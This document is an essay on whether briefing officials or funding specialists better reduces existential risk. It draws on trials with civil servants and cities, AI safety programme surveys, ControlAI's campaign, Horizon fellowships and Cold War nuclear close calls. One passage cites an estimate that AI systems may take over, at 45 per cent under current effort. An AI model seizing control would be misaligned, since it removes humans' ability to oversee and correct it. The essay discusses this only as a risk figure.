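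In Pakistan, officials known as deputy ministers enter government through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year. The deputy ministers described in *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, a post on the World Bank's blog Development Impact, had only just joined, although the headline calls them senior. They are still likely decision-makers, because their careers may lead to posts where they advise the prime minister.

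In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) worked with an academy that trains policymakers. They used a lottery to give some recruits a textbook on how to tell whether one thing causes another, and the rest a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays, and discussed how to apply the book's ideas in their careers. The workshop counted for 5 per cent of their final result at the academy, so they had reason to take it seriously.

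Mehmood and colleagues then asked each recruit to choose between a programme to deworm schoolchildren and one to build computer laboratories in schools. After reading a summary of a randomised trial on the long-term benefits of deworming, the recruits chose again. Among those who had studied cause and effect, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 per cent. Only people who had previously underestimated the benefits changed their choice, as one would expect if they were responding to the evidence. Recruits who had read the self-help book did not shift towards deworming.

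The 40-point jump is far larger than any effect found in Brazil or the American courts, but it came from an exercise. Although the government was considering both programmes at the time, the recruits' answers were not binding, and they gave them soon after reading the summary. The longer-lasting result is that trained recruits scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's own exams on research methods and public policy, four to six months after the workshop. Those exams tested knowledge and skill, not decisions in office.

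The Brazilian mayors responded to research without training in how to read it, so it is puzzling that the untrained recruits did not. The two groups differed in seniority, country and subject, so it is hard to say why. If Mehmood and colleagues are right that training makes officials respond to evidence they would otherwise ignore, then a later briefing is more useful to someone who has had the training, which would make the two complementary parts of one person's education. A funder could teach recruits how to judge evidence and wait to give them a specific warning until they hold a post where they can use it.

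In *Altruism in governance*, the same team (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) tested whether teaching can change officials' motives by training junior deputy ministers in different schools of thought about altruism. Those who learned that empathy is useful became at least 0.4 standard deviations more altruistic than the others. They donated blood twice as often, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. They also visited orphanages more often, volunteered more in poor schools, and scored higher for teamwork in policy exercises.

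The blood donation results suggest that a change of outlook and a specific request can work together. People who had learned to think about others' needs gave more only when it was clear that someone needed them in particular. If ministers behave similarly, a general concern about pandemics may have no effect until an adviser tells them that a particular permit is dangerous. But refusing a permit is very different from giving blood, because a minister may lose her job over it and a donor gives up only half an hour.

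### Governments that ignore their own results

Persuading an official is not enough if her organisation carries on as before. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024), followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities, which tested small changes to the letters and messages the cities send to residents. The cities had chosen the trials, helped to run them and seen the results, yet they adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases.

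The best predictor of whether a city kept a change was whether it had tested a new version of a message it already sent. Cities kept about two thirds of those changes, but only about one in eight of those that required a new message. Someone only has to save the new wording of a letter that already goes out every year, whereas a new letter needs a budget, a list of addresses and a person who remembers to send it. The strength of the evidence for a change did little to predict whether the city kept it.

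These cities had no comparison group, so 27 per cent is not an estimate of d. The results do suggest that, after a briefing, an official worried about laboratory leaks will probably achieve more lasting change by adding a question to the form that laboratories already fill in than by proposing a new committee. Some decisions, such as refusing a permit, are complete once a minister signs a letter. But a minister who wants every gene-synthesis company to screen its orders needs an office that will still be checking in ten years.

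### Who gets the meeting

In Brazil, the researchers could reach mayors because the mayors' confederation invited them. Most outsiders have no such partner. Companies' spending on lobbying gives some idea of how much access is worth.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell immediately by 24 per cent and did not recover. The drop was larger when the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The senator's departure did not change what the lobbyist knew about policy, so clients had evidently been paying partly for the connection. Other contacts, skill and knowledge could explain much of the roughly three quarters of revenue that remained.

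Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, directly compared the value of lobbyists' connections and expertise. When a politician they knew moved to a different committee, lobbyists tended to follow the politician and take up the new subject, which suggests that they don't mainly sell expertise. Lobbyists with specialised knowledge earned more than others, but those connected to many politicians earned a considerably larger premium.

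Neither study measured whether lobbyists changed a politician's mind. A client may pay for a meeting that achieves nothing, or may pay for access because it already has experts. The results are therefore more useful for estimating what a campaign costs and how many officials it reaches than for estimating d. They suggest that a specialist who knows a great deal about viruses but has no contacts in the ministry will struggle to be heard, and that a funder should spread its contacts, since each one loses much of its value when the official leaves. They also fit Green-Lowe's complaint that the field has too few advocates. But taxes and tariffs already have many experts. Knowledge should be worth more on a subject where perhaps a few dozen people understand the danger than it is in the ordinary market for lobbying.

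### A range for d

The Brazilian session is the best starting point because it was short, the researchers assigned invitations at random, and they measured what governments did. It gives a shift of about 10 points after 15 to 24 months. Halving this seems prudent, because barely statistically significant estimates tend to shrink in repeat studies, and the mayors who came were probably easier to persuade than those who stayed away. That leaves about 5 points for an inexpensive, uncontroversial decision within about two years.

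Precautions against existential risk often cost money, annoy powerful people, or need new machinery. No experiment shows how much this reduces the effect of a briefing. In the American cities, changes that needed a new message survived about a fifth as often as those that did not. Applying that ratio as a rough guide reduces the estimated shift to 1 point. The true reduction could be much greater when a company's revenue is at stake. It could also be smaller, since judges shifted by 16 points on contested questions, although they had a hundred hours of teaching and could not lose their jobs over the result.

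The last adjustment is for the effect fading over time. If the decision comes ten years after the briefing, about eight of those years fall after the period the Brazilian study covered. An effect that halves every five years falls to a third of its size over that time, and one that halves every two years falls to a sixteenth. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth for officials. The table gives the resulting values of d in percentage points.

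| Decision | Within two years | After ten years, slow fading | After ten years, fast fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and uncontroversial | 5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Costly or contested | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

A reasonable range for d is therefore about 0.1 to 5 percentage points, with a middle guess of roughly half a point for a costly precaution about five years away. The 2 points assumed in the example of 1,000 briefings are in the upper part of that range, which is plausible for an easy decision soon after the briefing but optimistic for most decisions that worry people who study existential risk.

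If a specialist removes 0.001 points of risk a year and the example's other numbers stay the same, nudges and specialists are equally good at a d of 0.5 points. The middle guess for d is also 0.5 points, so these experiments can't show which is better in general, but they can for specific cases. For a cheap safeguard that an official can adopt this year, nudges would be ten times as good as specialists. For a contested decision ten years away, specialists would be about eight times as good if the effect of nudges fades quickly.

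The range assumes that the average effect is in the intended direction. These experiments only used messages about the benefits of a policy or a way of thinking, so they didn't test whether a warning about a dangerous technology would backfire.

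## What outreach and training programmes report

The experiments with mayors and judges did not involve existential risk. For efforts that do, the main evidence is what programmes report about themselves, such as how many careers they changed or how many lawmakers they briefed. Most of it comes from people who ran, funded or supported the work, and none of the programmes compared its participants with similar people it had left out. But the reports give some idea of costs, which the earlier calculations had to assume.

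### How specialists say they got there

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about what had led them into their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes the results. Each survey covered a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents named their four most important influences in answer to an open-ended question, so they could write "my partner", for example.

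In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Of the 329 people in her table, 82 (25 per cent) named a university group, 66 (20 per cent) named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, 38 (12 per cent) named the effective altruism movement's conferences, and 37 (11 per cent) named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. A blog costs very little per reader, so light contact can apparently produce specialists as well as slightly better-informed officials.

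Bergal lists several reasons to distrust the figures. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programmes the funder supported. And the answers mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022.

A larger problem is that everyone surveyed had already entered the field or come close, so the survey can't show how many people attended the same meetings and chose other careers. Suppose five specialists credit a university group that had 50 members, and five others credit a group that had 500. The groups look equally good in the survey, although the smaller one produced specialists at ten times the rate.

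Someone who ranks an influence among her top four might still have done the same work without it. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that friends at Oxford had perhaps brought forward her interest in AI safety by six months, though this led to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker there, would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but became useful much faster with a grant and a fellowship. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he runs, wouldn't exist without MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Bergal chose these people and says they are to some extent cherry-picked.

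Claire Zabel has proposed recruiting people by describing the danger rather than the philosophy. The survey supports her admission that few specialists had joined the field because of the danger alone, since most of the top answers in 2023 had links to effective altruism. But fewer recruiters used the approach she proposes, so respondents had fewer of them to name, and Bergal thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

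Counts of alumni have the advantage of including people who left. ML4Good has run more than 20 AI safety bootcamps in ten countries. Its founder, who also heads CeSIA, reports that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work at places such as the EU's AI Office, MATS and Britain's AI Security Institute. That share, about 37 per cent, is impressive, but people who apply to an AI safety bootcamp are already looking for a way into the field. If 25 per cent of the alumni, or about 100 people, would have found one anyway, the bootcamps added about 50 specialists.

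### The multiplier argument

Bergal uses the survey to support what people in the field call the multiplier argument. Someone can spend a little time working on the problem directly, or spend it persuading an equally talented friend to work on the problem for the rest of the friend's career. If the friend agrees, the recruiter has nearly doubled her own lifetime impact.

Whether recruiting is worthwhile depends on how valuable the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily she can change someone's career. Suppose careers last 30 years and a specialist gives up one year of research to recruit. Recruiting adds more research than it displaces if that year has better than a 1 in 30 chance of producing an additional specialist as good as she is. If her recruit would have entered the field six months later anyway, she gains only half a year of work for the year she gave up.

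Recruiting is harder to justify if the danger is close. If only the next five years matter, a recruit who starts after one year has four years left to contribute, so the recruiter needs a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 30. Bergal replies that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year. One reader expected that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, but agreed that this matters much less for policy and communications.

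80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* credits part of the field's growth to the interest that large language models generated, but argues, citing Coefficient Giving's survey, that the field would have grown far less without active recruitment. 80,000 Hours is not a neutral judge of this, since it was the second most common answer in that survey.

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. At the $125,000 a year assumed earlier for a specialist's salary and training, that would pay for 1,200 years of specialist work. Programmes would need to create only 40 additional 30-year careers to produce as much work, but those recruits would need salaries too. The multiplier argument is therefore most persuasive when good people are scarcer than money.

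Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare this work with working on the problem directly. Her intuition is that many recent recruits to larger safety organisations could help found or run training programmes instead, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her he didn't know how many of them could do this. He thought it was very unclear whether MATS or Redwood had found the better way to increase research, though he considered MATS at least competitive.

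Her argument is about whether specialists should recruit more specialists, so it doesn't count against informing officials. She would like to see projects such as introductory workshops on AI risk for policymakers, journalists and academics.

Leaders in the field also seem to want people who can do that kind of work. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. They were asked to pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, and most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15 per cent. In memos for the event, attendees broadly agreed that talent limits AI safety more than funding does. One wanted programmes to recruit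 experienced people who could found organisations, and complained that most fellowships act as internships for AI companies.

As one reader objected, the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, and had given them memos by prominent members of the group to read. The survey is therefore better evidence of what insiders think is neglected than of what works. But if the insiders are right, the next specialists to train are largely those who will approach ministers.

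### What one campaign of briefings achieved

The most detailed record of such cold outreach comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In December 2024 it began approaching British parliamentarians, none of whom it knew. By 5 May 2026, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures on a public statement, 93 from members at Westminster and 32 from members of the devolved legislatures. The assessors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

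Their staffing figures can be used to check the 20 hours per person assumed in the example of 1,000 briefings. The table uses a 2,000-hour working year and includes only the staff who dealt with lawmakers.

| Country | Staff time | People or offices met | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 people for 16 months | 160 meetings | 50 |
| Canada | 1 person for 9 months | 100 lawmakers | 15 |
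| United States | 1.2 people for 9 months | 90 congressional offices | 20 |

The British figure is high partly because the same staff did other work, such as helping to draft legislation. Twenty hours looks realistic for arranging and holding one meeting, but not for the several meetings in the example. If five meetings took 50 hours in total, the campaign in the example would achieve two fifths as much per hour of work.

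After a meeting, 48.5 per cent of the parliamentarians who didn't already support the campaign signed its statement. That rate would yield about 78 signatures from 160 meetings, so many of the 125 people probably signed by email or before their meeting. The rate is far higher than any in the experiments with officials, but signing a statement is different from adopting a policy. The parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting were also presumably more open to the message than those who ignored the email.

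Signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also commits a politician to less than it might seem. The statement opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority, and a politician can sign that without agreeing with them. The statement itself then claims that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems. On the CeSIA essay's scale, signing shows that a politician has reached Level 0 and perhaps Level 1, but it gives little evidence of what they would do if their party disagreed.

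Some signatories did more than sign. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March, MPs tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. One ControlAI supporter drafted it with the group's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered it by the time of the assessment, so the campaign had led to debates and a proposal but no law. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that Luciana Berger, a peer and former Labour MP, was leading the effort in the Lords through ControlAI.

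In Canada, the briefings led to parliamentary hearings. According to Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, the witnesses included Andrea and a colleague, as well as people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The briefings and the specialists complemented each other, because the briefings created an audience that the specialists could then address.

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI gained about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in its one year, and Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. But the assessors chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which asked for very different commitments. The comparison shows that ControlAI recruited quickly, but not whether fast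 recruitment leads to laws. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask did lead to the Climate Change Act of 2008, after about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion.

A network of lawmakers can shrink quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. The earlier estimates of fading assumed that an official stays in office while her memory weakens, but an elected lawmaker may lose her seat.

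The assessors admit that some signatories might have reached similar views without a briefing. They still consider ControlAI the main cause, because they know of no other country where parliamentarians have acknowledged the extinction risk so strongly. The American figures weaken this argument somewhat. ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress, but 40 had publicly discussed the subject by mid-2026. Discussing the subject is a weaker commitment than signing, but some of the same change was evidently happening without ControlAI's briefings.

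### Why agreement may not lead to action

For *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss interviewed 53 lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. One told him that lawmakers often ask how they can think about extinction when there are "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". This is an advocate's account of what lawmakers say, but it fits ControlAI's results reasonably well. A lawmaker can sincerely agree with a campaigner in a half-hour meeting and sign the statement, then spend the rest of her week on more immediate problems such as hospital waiting lists.

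Other lawmakers have reacted more strongly, at least in words. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, testified to a Senate panel on the existential risks of AI. Senator Mitt Romney responded that testimony by Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott was a specialist and his testimony took an afternoon, so this may be close to the most a nudge can achieve. People also remember this example because it is striking.

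The head of CeSIA, a think tank, thinks most policymakers have never had a conversation about existential risk from AI. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that about 7 per cent raised concerns about loss of control, but only around ten described the risk in existential terms. Even organisations that worry about extinction often leave it out. In another international consultation, about ten groups, most of which had signed an appeal for limits on AI, made a joint submission that named no specific risk because they feared officials would stop reading. If this is typical, many officials who have met specialists have still not heard about the risk of extinction.

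The essay's case for political will also rests on how much governments could achieve. It cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent with roughly the current level of effort, and at about 19 per cent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. His earlier figure for the agreement was 7 per cent, which, according to the essay, would now require a near-ideal version. In the formula for a campaign of nudges, such an agreement would make V 26 percentage points instead of 1. A campaign could then match the example of 1,000 briefings even if each role-holder's view settled the matter in fewer than 1 per cent of cases (c), rather than 20 per cent. But an agreement between rival countries needs many people's consent, so c could easily be lower than that, and Greenblatt's figures are one person's judgement.

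### How programmes could test themselves

Adding a comparison group would improve these records more than collecting larger numbers. ControlAI had signed up about 9 per cent of British parliamentarians, which left around 1,280. It could randomly choose half of them to approach this year, leave the rest until next year, and count how many in each half speak or table questions on the subject in the meantime. At its recent pace it would meet only about 120 people in that year, so it could detect only a large effect, though a bigger team could learn more. Parliamentarians also talk to each other, which would blur the difference between the two halves.

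Training programmes could test their effect more easily. Applications to AI safety programmes have multiplied, according to the CeSIA essay, so a programme could choose by lottery among applicants it rates about equally. Comparing the careers of winners and losers five years later would give a much better estimate of how much the programme changed careers than asking the winners what influenced them.

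Without such tests, small differences in wording can make a programme look larger than it is. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon, an American non-profit, had placed 150 fellows by December 2025. But the sentence it quotes from Horizon's own review refers to more than 150 people whose move into technology policy was made possible by any of Horizon's programmes, and the number of fellows was much smaller.

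### Specialists inside government offices

The Horizon Fellowship falls between the two approaches. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes placements of up to two years in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks for experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. In a job advertisement, Horizon reports that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and is placing another 35 in 2026. It also reports that it has found a post for every fellow and that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy and public service.

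Alumni staying on is better evidence than full placement that offices find Horizon's fellows useful, because Horizon can pay a fellow's salary, which gives the office an expert for free. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes two fellows who received offers to continue in government. One had supported export controls while working on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied export controls at the agency that administers them.

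Placing a fellow in a decision-maker's office solves the timing problem that makes nudges uncertain. A minister may have forgotten her briefing by the time a laboratory's application arrives, but an adviser down the corridor can remind her that morning. The adviser may also play a decisive role herself if she drafts a clause that nobody else in the office has time to read. Fellows are expensive, though. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first cohort. If that paid for 15 fellows (a guess), each cost about $200,000, as much as 200 briefings at the price given earlier.

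Not every Horizon fellow is a dedicated specialist on existential risk. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term dangers, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. A funder who cares only about extinction therefore also pays for fellows who don't specialise in it.

It is also hard to know what any of them changed, because an adviser's work goes out under the senator's name. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it.

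### Who should pay for advice to officials

Critics worry about this same closeness to power. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) called this covert influence in a Fortune newsletter, but added no new findings to Politico's.

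Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest. He thought congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked at MIRI in 2013 whether elites would handle AI well, by then ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and sat on Anthropic's board.

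Others objected that the fellows might crowd out other issues. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing advanced AI would protect the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress gives technology so little attention that it may act only once. If he is right, persuading a senator to care about extinction makes Congress less likely to address other problems.

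Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policies, that Horizon does not steer fellows to particular offices, and that it now operates independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Senate offices said that senior staff supervise the fellows and senators make the decisions. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other groups also do so. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists in House and Senate offices for 2026, the programme's sixteenth cohort.

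Part of Horizon's reply doesn't fully match the documents. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that candidates were screened for their beliefs. Horizon's fellowship page no longer included this language by the time of Politico's report.

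Zwetsloot's best argument is that offices without their own experts depend on company lobbyists. Ideally, he says, government would employ enough experts to make Horizon unnecessary. Access to government can be uneven. In Britain, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI. But an oil company could use Zwetsloot's argument to justify putting its own engineers in an energy committee's office, so the shortage of experts doesn't by itself determine who should pay them.

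David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. This seems the strongest of the demands, because programmes can easily meet it and it lets an office discount advice when it sees reason to. The same demand would apply to informal briefings. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several people a proposal for licensing AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. ControlAI's campaign is easier to defend on this point, since it publishes the names of the politicians who support it and the statement they signed. Openness also helps a funder who hopes to influence a decision years away, because an official who later discovers an undisclosed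 backer may reject both the adviser and the warning.

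## Four episodes from nuclear and biological weapons policy

ControlAI and Horizon are too new to show whether what an official learns now will affect a dangerous decision twenty years later. Older episodes from the nuclear and biological arms races are more informative because historians know how they ended. The same five questions apply to each episode: who held the decisive role, whether anyone had influenced that person beforehand, what specialists supplied, what a likely replacement would have done, and how good the evidence is.

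### A submarine with one nuclear torpedo

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The warhead had an explosive power of 10 kilotons, according to a passage by the historian Serhii Plokhy in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021). The crew had custody of the torpedo, and Soviet weapons did not yet have devices that blocked unauthorised use (Podvig, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025), so the crew could physically have fired it without Moscow's help.

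The best-known account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the head of the submarine's radio-intercept team. The submarine was submerged and its batteries were almost flat. The temperature was at least 45°C and officers were fainting from the bad air. American ships were dropping practice depth charges, which sounded to the crew like sledgehammer blows on a metal barrel. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. Then he consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. A Russian newspaper first published the story in 1995, but it became widely known only after a conference in Havana in 2002. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents,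 said then that Arkhipov had "saved the world" (*Papers*, Lawrence Journal-World).

Later accounts place the worst moment after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) describes an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. According to Ketov, Savitsky thought the American ships and planes around him were attacking, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. But the signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. Ketov said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News summarises Plokhy's account, which draws on the memories of two of B-59's officers. In that version, the preparations had gone so far that the crew had to close the torpedo tube doors afterwards.

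None of these witnesses saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but his only known public statement, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), leaves out his own part. He said that the searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge, so the captain could not give any orders, and that when the captain could see again, the plane was clearly firing past them. He added that a captain might have dived by instinct, and that once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at it. Arkhipov was angry with the journalist who had published the story, so he had reason to play it down.

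Historians disagree about how close this came to a launch. Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the story contradictory oral history and endorses another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to consider nuclear weapons more than once. Both may be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without Arkhipov the captain would have fired one time in ten, and that a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to all-out war one time in five. Arkhipov's presence would then have removed a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, which a sceptic could call small but which was still worth removing. Even an all-out war might have left enough survivors to rebuild,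 in which case it would not have been an existential catastrophe.

The National Interest's *Exposed* reports that the approval of two officers would normally have been enough to launch, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he, the chief of staff, happened to be on this boat. Without him, the other two officers would probably have made the decision alone. Two other submarines of the brigade offer a rough comparison. The Americans forced both to the surface and neither used its nuclear torpedo, although the commanders' draft report claimed that a torpedo had been fired at one of them. But three encounters without a launch are only weak evidence that a launch was unlikely, because even if each captain had a 30 per cent chance of firing, all three would hold their fire about a third of the time.

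A campaign of nudges probably could not have reached Arkhipov, because a list of people likely to decide about nuclear war, drawn up in 1960, would have contained presidents and generals. Writers often trace his caution to an earlier reactor accident on the submarine K-19, which killed several of his crewmates, but nobody can test that explanation. Only the Soviet Navy could have briefed every officer with a say over a nuclear torpedo, and it could have done so with little effort. The most useful thing to teach them was how American ships would signal submarines to surface, rather than the horror of nuclear war. Washington had described these signals to Moscow, and Peace News reports that the message reached B-59 before it dived. It didn't help much, since a crew inside the hull could hardly tell practice charges from real ones.

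### A false alarm and the command centres above it

Stanislav Petrov is at least as famous as Arkhipov, but his role was less decisive. He was the officer in charge at the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite centre on the night of 26 September 1983, when its computer reported several missiles on their way from the United States. In the account given in The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, he broke protocol by not informing his superiors, and so averted a panicked retaliation. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that his decision may have prevented all-out nuclear war.

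Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disagrees with both. Petrov did inform his superiors. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov then reported through the same chain that he judged it false. He had checked the satellite's visual picture and seen no launch. He also thought that a surprise American attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that a system in service for less than a year could easily be wrong.

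If he had confirmed the alarm, several things would still have had to happen before a launch:

- The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would have had to believe it.
- The political and military leaders, in a conference call, would have had to issue a "preliminary command", which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order.
- The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

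In a false alarm there are no explosions. Even without the last step, if each of the three centres had a 20 per cent chance of being fooled, all three would be fooled less than 1 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation understates the risk because it assumes the centres' errors were independent, when each centre relied partly on the one below.

Two earlier incidents suggest that other Soviet officers usually doubted their machines too. In January 1978 a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran a training programme without telling anyone, and the screens at the General Staff showed a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent a combat-alert order to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and officers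 at all but one recognised it as a mistake. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), concludes that someone would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false in any case, though he works mostly from memoirs and interviews because almost no documents are available. He adds that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Petrov did not know either, and he needed courage to contradict the computer.

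Specialists had made Petrov less pivotal long before he came on duty. In the late 1960s a Soviet commission compared nuclear strategies and recommended riding out an attack before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. The engineers who then built the command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. After that, a funder would have gained very little by briefing every duty officer in the early-warning army. On B-59, which had no such safeguards, one captain's temper mattered a great deal. When the same dangerous decision could fall to any of thousands of unknown people, changing the procedure once may do more than influencing all of them. But leaders have to adopt the procedure and can later abandon it. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned launching on warning, although Podvig suspects the basic procedure has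 changed little.

People who have reviewed the whole set of close calls draw opposite lessons. Pelopidas, in *Too Close for Comfort*, thinks the world has been lucky. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, thinks that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge have been careful and the incidents were less close than their reputations suggest. The evidence on Petrov favours Tertrais's view, but the evidence on B-59 poses at least some difficulty for it.

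### Szilard's approaches to the White House

Nobody outside the Soviet armed forces tried to influence Arkhipov or Petrov. The physicist Leo Szilard, by contrast, tried to influence a president and enlisted Einstein's help three times.

In July 1939 Szilard worked out that uranium and graphite might sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and worried that Germany would buy the uranium of the Belgian Congo. He later recalled that his first plan was for Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, to warn Belgium. A fellow refugee sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for the New Deal, and Sachs offered to take a letter to Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one because he didn't know how much Roosevelt would read. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August, and Sachs delivered it in October.

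Two earlier approaches to the Navy had failed. In the spring, Enrico Fermi, already a Nobel laureate, had explained the subject to a Navy committee. The only result was that a Navy adviser telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy could hardly fund such research. After the letter, Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee. At its first meeting, the Army's representative said that morale, not weapons, wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that, if so, the Army's budget could be cut, and the representative then agreed to $2,000 for graphite.

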